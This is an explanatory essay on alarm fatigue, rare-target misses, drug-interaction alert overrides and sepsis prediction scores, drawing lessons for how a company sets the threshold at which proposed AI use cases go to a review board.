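Joachim Meyer, a human factors researcher, distinguished two ways of depending on a warning system. Compliance means acting when the system gives a warning, and reliance means relaxing when it gives none. For example, a pilot complies by checking the engine after every alarm and relies by ignoring the gauges between alarms. In Meyer's account, false alarms mainly reduce compliance, while misses mainly reduce reliance.

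Eye movements can reveal reliance, because a pilot who no longer trusts a quiet alarm will look at the gauges more often. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (2005), Wickens, Dixon and colleagues recorded where people looked as they flew a simulated drone with a fallible diagnostic aid. In a 2007 experiment, Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley found that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses seemed to reduce only reliance.

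People don't always comply more with warnings that are more reliable. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) tested sound cues for hazards in road scenes. When the cues included false alarms as well as misses, participants ignored them whether the cues' reliability was high or low. The paper also cites driving-simulator studies in which compliance stayed about the same as the false-alarm rate changed. So an organisation can't assume that halving its needless escalations will make the board take the remaining ones much more seriously.

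In AI deployment review, reliance concerns the cases that triage does not escalate. A product team and its managers may take the lack of an escalation as proof that somebody checked the system and found it safe. Laboratory participants lose this confidence when they notice the aid's misses, but a company may not notice a missed case for months, if at all, so people can keep relying on a triage process with poor sensitivity.

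### How bad an aid can be before it is worse than none

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon combined the results of 20 studies and estimated that a diagnostic aid does more harm than good when its reliability is below about 70%. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts this break-even point at around 75%, equivalent to a d′ of 1.35, and warns that people may keep depending on a less reliable aid even when they would do better to ignore it.

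Both percentages would make poor minimum standards for triage, because if 2% of use cases are high-risk, a process that never escalated anything would be right 98% of the time. The d′ figure avoids this problem, but it is a demanding standard. The tool for predicting violence by discharged patients, with a d′ of about 1.3, would fall just short of it.

The comparison with having no aid also suits a cockpit better than a review board. Participants in these experiments could usually check the raw readings themselves, though often at the expense of another task. A board can't read all 2,000 use cases, so the practical alternative to weak triage is another way of choosing cases, such as random sampling. Triage that is too inaccurate to help a pilot could still be better than a random sample.

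### Warnings that show how likely the danger is

An ordinary alarm is the same whether the danger is nearly certain or unlikely. In 1988 Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz tested "likelihood alarm displays", which use colours or spoken phrases to indicate how probable the danger is. Participants did a tracking task while judging from four numbers whether a signal was present. The graded alarms helped them divide their attention between the two tasks and did not necessarily add to their mental load.

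A plain flag discards information about risk. At the invented company, a cut-off of 1.0 escalates 345 cases, 65 of which score above 2.0. About 31% of those 65 are high-risk, compared with 5% of the other 280, but a board that sees only "escalated" has no reason to read the 65 more carefully.

People do not automatically make good use of the extra information, though. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, an accurate aid (d′ = 3) gave participants a verdict and an estimate of its certainty on every trial. Participants who used it performed little better than the least efficient method of combining judgements that the researchers modelled, while pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently. Printing a probability at the top of a case file may therefore change little unless the board's procedure uses it, for example to order the agenda or allot time to each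 case.

### Why people miss rare targets

The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with a search task loosely modelled on airport baggage screening. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, with their decision cut-off shifting by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to distinguish targets from other items, called d′ in signal detection theory, did not reliably change. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. The average shift may be too high, because smaller studies reported larger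 shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

A stricter cut-off can be correct, since a lower base rate also raises the optimal threshold. It is harmful when a miss could do such serious harm that people should keep reporting faint suspicions, as in cancer screening or the review of dangerous AI systems.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, argued that many misses of rare targets are motor errors, in which people notice the target but have already pressed the "absent" key out of habit. They asked 20 young adults to look for tools among pictures of toys, birds, food and clothes. Ten participants could not change their answers. They missed 10% of the tools when 50% of the displays contained one, 19% when 10% did and 31% when 2% did. The other ten could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and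 they missed 4%, 10% and 10% at the same three rates. With so few participants, the experiment could not rule out that rarity still has a smaller effect when people can correct their answers.

Such slips are unlikely to matter much to a board that discusses a case for an hour and can reopen it before launch. They are more plausible for a junior reviewer clicking through dozens of intake forms. That reviewer should be able to pull back a form after passing it.

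Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the effect would extend to radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Later evidence suggests that it also occurs in slower work by experts. In a study described in *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, researchers slipped 50 scans with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal breast screening work over nine months. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate of cancer in such screening at three or four per 1,000 women in North America. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. When six radiologists read the same 100 scans in a separate session, where half the scans showed cancer, they missed 12%. They may also have been more alert because they knew it was a test, so rarity might not explain the whole difference.

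Boredom is another possible cause. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. After a quarter of the displays, they reported whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect. The researchers did not control whose mind wandered, so the causal claim is weaker than the title suggests. Still, a long run of dull cases could plausibly have the same effect on a committee. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) also links the effect to motivation, which is a reason to expect a smaller effect among reviewers who care about the outcome than among students earning course credit.

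### When rarity makes reviewers stricter

Caruso and colleagues found that rare targets shifted people further towards answering "absent" when they learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. A review board rarely gets such prompt feedback, and without it, rarity can instead shift people towards answering "present".

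In one 2018 experiment, David Levari and colleagues asked volunteers to play members of a research ethics committee. As clearly unethical proposals became less common, the volunteers began to reject ambiguous proposals that they would previously have accepted. This task was much closer to a review board's work than searching for letters or tools is. The result suggests that a board with a low escalation threshold might start to treat minor problems as serious ones. The board would then delay or block some of the extra harmless cases, as well as spend time reading them.

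A lack of feedback does not always produce this result. Neither Fleck and Mitroff nor Dewis and colleagues gave their participants feedback, yet people in both experiments missed more of the rare targets. A board could check which way its standards have moved by judging a few old cases again without seeing its earlier decisions.

Triage reviewers are at greater risk of missing rare targets than the board is, because triage filters out most of the harmless cases before the board sees them. Lowering the threshold sends more harmless cases to the board, which makes its conditions more like those of triage.

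A board that often sees high-risk cases may still rarely see a particular danger. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A board that regularly stops privacy violations could similarly overlook a rare biological hazard.

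### People who check AI outputs

Recent experiments have applied these ideas to people who work with AI. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm* (2026) studied people who check whether two faces matched by software belong to the same person. At the strictest setting, untrained reviewers caught about 80% of the software's false matches, with a d′ of about 1. Under the standard signal detection model, reviewers with these scores would also reject roughly 44% of the genuine matches. Much of their apparent vigilance may therefore have been a general tendency to reject matches.

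Stricter settings produced fewer false matches, but the remaining ones were harder for people to detect. A higher escalation threshold could affect a board similarly, by removing the needless escalations that are easiest to dismiss and leaving those that most resemble real dangers. The board might then spend more time on each case, even as the number of cases fell.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied people who label images to train AI. In a student experiment where 10% of the images showed cancerous blood cells, participants missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous images. Majority votes by seven people missed even more. If each of three independent reviewers misses 30% of dangerous cases, a majority vote misses about 22%. But if each misses 60%, a majority vote misses about 65%, because each reviewer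 is more likely to miss a dangerous case than to catch it. Letting any one of the three stop a case would reduce the misses to 22% but cause more false alarms.

The same paper tested remedies with 290 people on a commercial labelling platform, where 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. Participants also saw images with known answers and received feedback on them. When 50% of the images with known answers showed cancerous cells, rather than 20%, participants missed fewer cancers in the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms.

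Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers also helped. With the less favourable feedback, groups of nine missed about 28% of the cancers when they gave yes-or-no answers. When they gave probabilities, which the researchers then adjusted using the known images, they missed about 9% and raised false alarms on about 3% of the healthy cells. The group average had to be adjusted too, because adjusting only each person's estimates left them too low. A review board has too few cases with known outcomes to copy the adjustment, but its members could write down a probability before they discuss a case. They could then ask about a single estimate of 40% among several of 5%, which a majority vote might hide.

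### Seeding known targets

Many remedies have failed to reduce the prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback increased the detection of rare targets, but they also increased false alarms.

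A period of frequent targets can improve detection even after targets become rare again. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which newly trained airport screeners examined five sets of X-rays. Weapons were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners did better on the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

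Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, compared using bursts with scattering known targets among the ordinary displays. Both methods helped 102 students find rare letters without increasing false alarms. The gains were moderate. In a later experiment with 81 students, scattering known targets raised the share of real targets found from 68.7% to 74.4%. When students had to look for two different letters and all the known targets were the same letter, they got no better at finding the other.

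Many countries require a similar system at airports, where software inserts fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. Becker and colleagues cite research finding that airports that adopted the system detected more threats than those that did not, though other differences between the airports may have contributed. Seeding may add little where two people already examine every case. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

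The main obstacles to seeding cases in AI review are writing enough of them and making them varied. To raise the share of high-risk cases in the invented company's triage from 2% to 10%, someone would have to write about 178 convincing dangerous proposals a year. If most of them concerned facial recognition, reviewers might improve at spotting facial recognition but little else. A short practice session on varied past failures, just before reviewers start a batch of forms, would need far fewer cases and be closer to what helped the airport screeners.

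## Override rates in drug-safety alerts

Outside the laboratory, hospital prescribing software records how doctors respond to warnings about real patients.

Two medicines interact when one changes the effect of the other, for example by slowing its breakdown until it reaches a toxic level. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks it against the patient's other medicines and displays an alert if any pair is on its list of risky combinations. The doctor can accept the alert, usually by cancelling one of the two drugs, or override it and prescribe both.

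*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) describes how drug-interaction alerts work at University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium. If the hospital's experts have classed a drug pair as "very severe", the doctor must type a reason and confirm it with a password before going ahead. A "severe" pair produces a pop-up that needs no override. For all other pairs, the doctor sees only a bar on the screen and can open it for details.

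### Most alerts end in an override

*Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era* (Bryant, Fletcher and Payne, 2014) examined four days of prescribing in a large US teaching hospital system. The 461 physicians saw 2,455 alerts and overrode 2,280, or 93%. Some alerts concerned allergies; for drug interactions alone, the override rate was 95.1%. The hospitals had already worked hard to improve the system and reduce the number of alerts.

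Doctors in Leuven overrode 88.2% of the 38,409 very severe alerts that appeared over two years, despite the danger and the effort of typing a reason for each override.

Recent override rates vary widely. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) reports that clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts from 2023. Severity made almost no difference, as clinicians overrode 98.5% of the alerts about life-threatening reactions. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Clinicians overrode 882 of these 2,361 alerts (37%). They overrode 60% if the patient had taken such a painkiller before, but only about 4% if not. An alert seems to have much more influence when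 it tells the prescriber something new about a patient with no history of taking the drug.

### Two hospitals, one with tiered alerts

Some systems give every alert the same appearance. Biady, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, showed 20 Australian doctors and pharmacists the 20 most frequent alerts from a teaching hospital, all classified as "major-contraindicated". One pharmacist said that seeing "Major" on everything might make each warning seem less important.

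Tiering is meant to solve this problem by presenting alerts differently according to severity. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals that used the same interaction-checking service from February 2004 to February 2005. An earlier master's project, *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level* (Paterno, 2006), describes the two designs. At the untiered hospital, every alert interrupted the prescriber, who could override it by typing a reason. At the tiered hospital, prescribers had to drop one of the two drugs if the pair was in the most severe tier. They could override a middle-tier alert by giving a reason, and lowest-tier alerts appeared as on-screen notes that required no response.

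| | Tiered hospital | Untiered hospital |
|---|---|---|
| **Alerts analysed** | 31,876 | 39,474 |
| **Accepted, overall** | 29% | 10% |
| **Accepted, most severe** | 100% | 34% |
| **Accepted, moderately severe** | 29% | 10% |

The software guaranteed the 100% acceptance rate. Its alerts were hard stops, which leave the prescriber no way to continue, so the rate would have been 100% even if nobody had read them. A hard stop also blocks a doctor who has a good reason to give both drugs. The 34% acceptance rate at the other hospital is more informative about behaviour, because prescribers there were free to choose and overrode about two-thirds of the alerts for the most dangerous combinations.

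The moderately severe alerts make a fairer comparison because prescribers at both hospitals could override them. But the hospitals had different ordering systems, staff and patients, any of which might explain part of the gap. The study also has no figures from the tiered hospital before it introduced tiers, so doctors there may always have been more willing to accept alerts.

If tiering caused the difference, it could have done so by showing how severe each alert was or by interrupting people less. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a presentation slide on the results, favours fewer interruptions as the likely explanation. The reduction could have been large, since Paterno found that 77% of 16,603 alerts in outpatient clinics using the same three tiers were in the tier that did not interrupt anyone. Studies that changed the alerts within one hospital can better separate the two effects.

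*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports the same pattern within a single hospital. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1.0% (517 of more than 52,000). Severity and compulsion rose together, so the figures can't show how much each contributed. Still, the low rate for reminders suggests that a review board sent a long list of cases "for information" may act on few of them.

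In AI review, a hard stop would be a rule that forbids a launch until the team removes a particular feature. It suits features that are never acceptable, and these should be rare. Only 73 of the 16,603 outpatient alerts were hard stops. A mandatory trigger is weaker because it leaves the decision to the board.

### When an override is the right decision

Many of the overrides in Leuven resulted from the software searching for interacting drugs within seven days before and after each order. Switching a patient from one anticoagulant to another therefore triggered an alert even if the patient never took the two together. Anticoagulant pairs produced half of all very severe alerts.

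Pharmacists in Leuven reviewed 14,320 of the overrides and recommended a change in 453 cases, or 3.2%. Doctors accepted 79.2% of those recommendations. The low rate of recommended changes suggests that most overrides were sensible. However, a half-time post covered both these reviews and other checks, so a hurried reviewer could have missed some mistakes.

The override rate alone is a poor measure of how useful an alert is. Doctors overrode 92.4% of the alerts for one large group of anticoagulant pairs, and also 92.4% of the alerts for drugs that can speed up the breakdown of another medicine. Among the overrides they reviewed, the pharmacists recommended a change after 1.1% in the anticoagulant group and 17.8% in the other.

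Physicians can override an alert and still follow its advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 6,551 of 7,098 alerts, or 92%. In a third of the overrides, the physician promised to monitor the patient as recommended, and in another 27%, the physician promised to adjust the dose as recommended. If they kept those promises, most of the overridden alerts still made the prescription safer.

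Stated reasons are weak evidence, however. Paterno examined alerts about the painkiller tramadol and the muscle relaxant cyclobenzaprine and found that clinicians had selected "Will adjust dose as recommended" 27 times, even though the alert did not recommend a dose.

Expert review of patients' records is a better test. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) studied US primary care practices whose alerts had already been screened to remove unimportant ones. Prescribers accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts, an unusually high share. The researchers sampled 496 overrides from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. Nearly a third were therefore mistakes, even though the system showed relatively few needless alerts.

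*High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* (Edrees, Amato and Wong, 2020) examined more than 16,000 alerts in a newly installed commercial system. Prescribers overrode nearly 96% of them, and reviewers judged 45.4% of those overrides appropriate. In a high-priority group, prescribers overrode 87% of alerts, and reviewers judged only 0.5% of those overrides appropriate.

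Multiplying the override rate by the share of overrides that reviewers questioned gives a rough count of bad overrides.

| Study | Overrides per 100 alerts | Share that reviewers questioned | Questioned overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van De Sijpe and colleagues | 88 | 3% | 3 |
| Slight and colleagues | 60 | 32% | 19 |
| Edrees and colleagues | 96 | 55% | 52 |

The primary care practices had the lowest override rate but about six times as many questioned overrides as Leuven. The comparison is loose because the reviewers used different standards and Slight and colleagues deliberately sampled the prescribers who overrode most. But it still shows that a lower override rate doesn't guarantee safer decisions.

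Edrees and colleagues found 5.1 adverse drug events (injuries from medicines) per 100 overrides. At least 94 of every 100 overrides therefore led to no recorded injury, although the reviewers considered more than half of all overrides inappropriate. Some of the injuries may have followed appropriate overrides, because a doctor can knowingly accept a risk when the alternatives are worse.

### One alert in eleven

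Another approach is to assess how many alerts justified action. Tukukino, Parodi López and colleagues (2022), in *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, studied 274 patients aged 65 or over at two Swedish health centres. The software displayed 405 alerts for 151 of them. Two specialist physicians reviewed the records and decided whether each alert justified further action before the patient's next regular visit. They concluded that 35 alerts (about 9%) did.

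If all of those alerts had required a response, a doctor who made no mistakes would have overridden 91% of them. That is close to the rates in Leuven and the US hospital system, so such rates could occur without alert fatigue.

The software's categories were a useful guide to which alerts mattered. Action was justified for four of nine alerts that advised against the combination, and for 31 of 197 that recommended precautions such as taking the drugs at different times. It was justified for none of the 199 alerts whose clinical relevance the database rated as uncertain or variable. Dropping that category would have halved the number of alerts without losing any that justified action in this sample, although finding none in 199 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

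The one-in-eleven figure probably understates the alerts' value. Many alerts needed no action because the doctor was already monitoring the patient's blood or had told the patient to take the drugs separately. Earlier alerts may have prompted some of those precautions.

The judgement was also difficult. Before discussing the cases, the two physicians agreed on 86% of the alerts, but they would have agreed on about 75% by chance because both usually decided that no action was necessary. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance with a maximum of 1, was only 0.44. Standards also vary between studies. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that experts considered 0% to 95% of interaction overrides appropriate, depending on the study. Experts who review AI use cases will probably disagree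 at least as much, since they have less evidence about what causes harm.

### Overload or desensitisation

Researchers have two main explanations for alert fatigue. The first is overload, where people receive so much information that they lack the time or attention to pick out what matters. The second is desensitisation, where people respond less to an alert the more often they see it. Overload calls for fewer and more relevant alerts, while changing an alert's appearance might reduce desensitisation.

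*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. If overload was the cause, clinicians with more work, more complex patients or more uninformative alerts should have accepted a smaller share of them. The researchers could not judge the relevance of so many alerts, so they used repeats for the same patient in the same year as a stand-in for uninformative ones.

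The likelihood of accepting any given reminder was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and a further 10% lower for each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeated reminders. The number of patients and visits made no detectable difference.

A 30% drop in acceptance is large enough for an extra reminder to reduce the total number accepted. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit, and median acceptance was 19.4%, which would give about 62 accepted reminders per 100 visits. With one more reminder per visit and acceptance 30% lower, the total would be about 57. This calculation assumes that the extra reminders caused the drop, which can't be established from observational data. Clinicians with more reminders may instead have received less useful ones.

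Other results fit the overload explanation less well. Clinicians who received more drug alerts were more likely to accept reminders, perhaps because they had sicker patients. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts themselves, so acceptance could fall almost no further and effects were hard to detect. Bryant and colleagues found no significant relationship between the number of alerts a physician saw and the number they overrode, though physicians in their study saw an average of only 1.3 alerts a day.

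Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitisation by tracking six newly introduced reminders to see whether acceptance peaked early and then declined. Only one, a reminder about flu vaccination, showed this pattern, and its acceptance probably fell because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on.

Six reminders are too few to rule desensitisation out. The clinicians also typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have stopped paying attention to reminders before the new ones arrived. In an earlier study that the paper cites, the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The faster dismissals that Wang and colleagues recorded in Singapore are also consistent with desensitisation, although practice alone can make people faster.

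Interviews suggest that irrelevance is a separate cause of overrides. One Australian hospital doctor told Biady and colleagues that standard anti-nausea drugs triggered the same heart-rhythm warning almost daily, and that staff clicked past it. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), hospital staff complained about alerts that appeared at the wrong moment or were irrelevant to their role. Some felt less fatigue from useless alerts because they had never relied on them. This resembles the cry-wolf effect more than exhaustion.

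The evidence therefore supports overload from many uninformative alerts somewhat better than it supports desensitisation, at least in primary care. For a review board, the closest equivalent of a repeated alert is a series of nearly identical proposals, such as the same meeting summariser from five departments. The board could decide on them as a group and review a later one only if its scope, data or users differ.

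### The share of escalations that change a decision

For a review board, the closest equivalent of an alert's acceptance rate is the share of escalations that change a decision. A decision changes if the board stops a use case, narrows it or requires a safeguard that the team would not otherwise have added. Approving a use case on the team's original terms corresponds to overriding an alert. To make the measure reliable, the team should write down its launch plan before the board discusses the case, because it is easy to claim afterwards that a safeguard was always planned.

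If the board changes only a low share of escalated cases, that does not prove that the threshold is too low. In the example with 2,000 use cases, under the assumed recognition rates, the board would change about 16% of escalated cases at the strictest cut-off, 8% at the middle one and 4% at the lowest. Yet it would stop more high-risk cases at the middle cut-off than at the strictest.

The board may also be at fault. If it recognised only half of the high-risk cases at the middle cut-off, the share would fall from 8% to 5%, and raising the threshold could hide the problem. As Leuven's pharmacists suggest, a second reviewer could re-examine a sample of the cases that the board approved unchanged, preferably without knowing its decision. Two people should judge each case independently, given how often the Swedish physicians disagreed.

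Successful review can also lower the share of cases in which the board changes a decision. Teams that know the board will ask for human checks may add them before submitting, just as the Swedish doctors were often already monitoring their patients. A small board may also go a long time without changing a decision, by chance. If each case has a 10% chance of a change, a board that sees 12 cases a year has a 28% chance of changing none in a given year.

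A high share can be equally misleading, because a board that adds a trivial condition to every approval would score 100%. Boards should therefore record how serious each change was and what harm it was meant to prevent.

The share is most useful when the board calculates it separately for each reason for escalation. Leuven's overall figure didn't show that anticoagulant alerts rarely needed a pharmacist's intervention, while alerts about faster drug breakdown needed one much more often. If the board reviews 100 cases from one trigger without changing any decisions, and a second review finds no mistakes in those cases, the company can narrow that trigger and leave the rest of the threshold alone.

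## Missed cases and false alarms in hospital monitoring and triage

Override records show how doctors responded to the alerts they received but contain little about dangers that triggered no alert. Research on sepsis scores and emergency triage can provide some of this missing information, because hospitals also know what happened to patients who fell below the threshold.

### An alarm every eight minutes

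A bedside monitor in an intensive care unit tracks a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen. It raises an alarm when a reading crosses a limit or when its software detects an abnormal rhythm. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five adult units at a San Francisco medical center for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, which works out to 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes at each bed.

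Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 audible alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient produced 45% of these alarms, so the overall figure is a poor estimate for a typical patient. False alarms made up about 32% of alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, and 95% of those for accelerated ventricular rhythm, a milder disturbance.

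Even true alarms rarely required treatment. Guidelines recommend drugs for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, only if it lasts at least 30 seconds. Drew and colleagues excluded one patient whose implanted device ended every episode. Of the other 168 true alarms for this rhythm, 12 were for episodes that lasted that long. All 12 episodes were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died. Nurses therefore could not safely ignore this type of alarm, even though it was usually unimportant.

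The hospital's own settings caused part of the problem. The manufacturer's default for accelerated ventricular rhythm was a silent message, but the hospital changed it to an audible warning. Those warnings made up over a third of the checked alarms, although the guidelines recommend no treatment for the rhythm. Another patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, just above the standard limit of 130. Nobody raised the limit for that patient, and the monitor produced 15,433 heart-rate alarms in six days.

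Many false alarms also occurred because the software didn't use all the available evidence. The monitors recorded seven views of the heart's electrical activity but displayed only two at the bedside. Motion such as toothbrushing could distort six views and leave the seventh clean. The nurse scientists could tell whether 94% of the checked alarms were true or false from the seven views alone, so better use of existing data could have removed many false alarms without a stricter threshold.

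Drew and colleagues checked alarms and not the quiet periods between them, so their figures don't show how many dangerous rhythms the monitors missed.

### What investigations of deaths add

Drew and colleagues also describe a widely reported 2010 death. A monitor repeatedly signalled a low heart rate before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing the alarms. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, a US federal agency, concluded that alarm fatigue contributed to the death. According to *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, the US Food and Drug Administration and the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, have also attributed fatal incidents to alarm fatigue.

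The 2010 case is good evidence that a patient can die because nobody responds to a danger the monitor detected. It is weaker evidence about how much each extra alarm raises the risk, because investigations start with a death, and a unit with just as many alarms but no deaths is not investigated. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* acknowledges that researchers lack evidence on exactly how the number of alarms affects alarm fatigue, though most accept that more alarms probably make it worse. If an overloaded AI review board approved a harmful system, an investigator would likewise need to check how the board performed in other busy months before blaming the workload.

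### A sepsis score that flagged many patients and missed most cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are easy to confuse with those of other illnesses. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of medical record software, sells a model that hundreds of hospitals adopted to calculate a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes.

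In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and other University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at their medical center. They used a cut-off of 6, within Epic's recommended range.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Score reached 6** | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| **Score stayed below 6** | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| **Total** | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

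The model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but caught only 33% of the sepsis cases. Flagging 18% at random would have caught 18% of the cases, so the model did less than twice as well as chance. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that staff would therefore have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. If they responded every time the score exceeded 6 and looked for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have needed 109 evaluations per case, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021).

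This model was poor at both catching dangerous cases and limiting false alarms because its scores barely separated the two groups of patients. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.63 (chance is 0.5), which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.47. The invented company with 2,000 use cases caught 34 of its 40 high-risk cases by escalating 345. With scores this weak, the same 345 escalations would catch only 12 or 13.

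The alerts added even less to what clinicians already knew. One in 38 flagged patients (183 in total) had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics.

### Epic's reply

In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich reports Epic's response that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and that a higher one would suit attending physicians and nurses. Epic advised each health system to set thresholds for each type of user. It also argued that the model could have identified the 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

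Setting thresholds by type of user is sensible, because a team whose whole job is to check on patients can tolerate more false alarms than a nurse with other duties. But a higher threshold would have raised the share of cases the model missed above 67%, and a lower one would have raised the share of hospitalisations it flagged above 18%. Epic's reply therefore addresses the false alarms but not the missed cases.

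Epic and the Michigan researchers also counted sepsis differently. Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. Singh explained that the company identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of federal agencies and ignored scores recorded after a clinician had acted. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong under its own definitions.

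Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and found an area under the curve of 0.65, though results differed widely between sites.

Timing matters because the original model used antibiotic orders as an input. A score that rises after a doctor prescribes antibiotics may predict sepsis accurately without giving the doctor new information. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the original model's area under the curve fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when researchers counted only predictions made before treatment. An AI triage score could likewise be accurate but uninformative if it rose whenever the legal department had already objected to a proposal.

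### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can train on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions across 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The new version did better at all four, with areas under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original.

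Wong and colleagues then found the cut-off at each system that would catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

| Health system | Cut-off needed | Flagged encounters with sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 20% |

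Emory's cut-off of 37 would have missed far more cases at Michigan, which needed a cut-off of 14 to catch the same share. All four systems had tuned the model to their own patients, so a score of 20 did not mean the same thing at each. Divisions of one company that score their own AI proposals could have the same problem, even if they all use the same form.

The last column covers patients who developed sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available. The model can't score such patients reliably, so Wong and colleagues left them out. Counting them as missed lowers Michigan's sensitivity from 60% to about 42%. The equivalent in AI review is a use case that launches before anyone submits a form. A company that measures triage only on submitted forms will overestimate the share of dangerous uses it catches.

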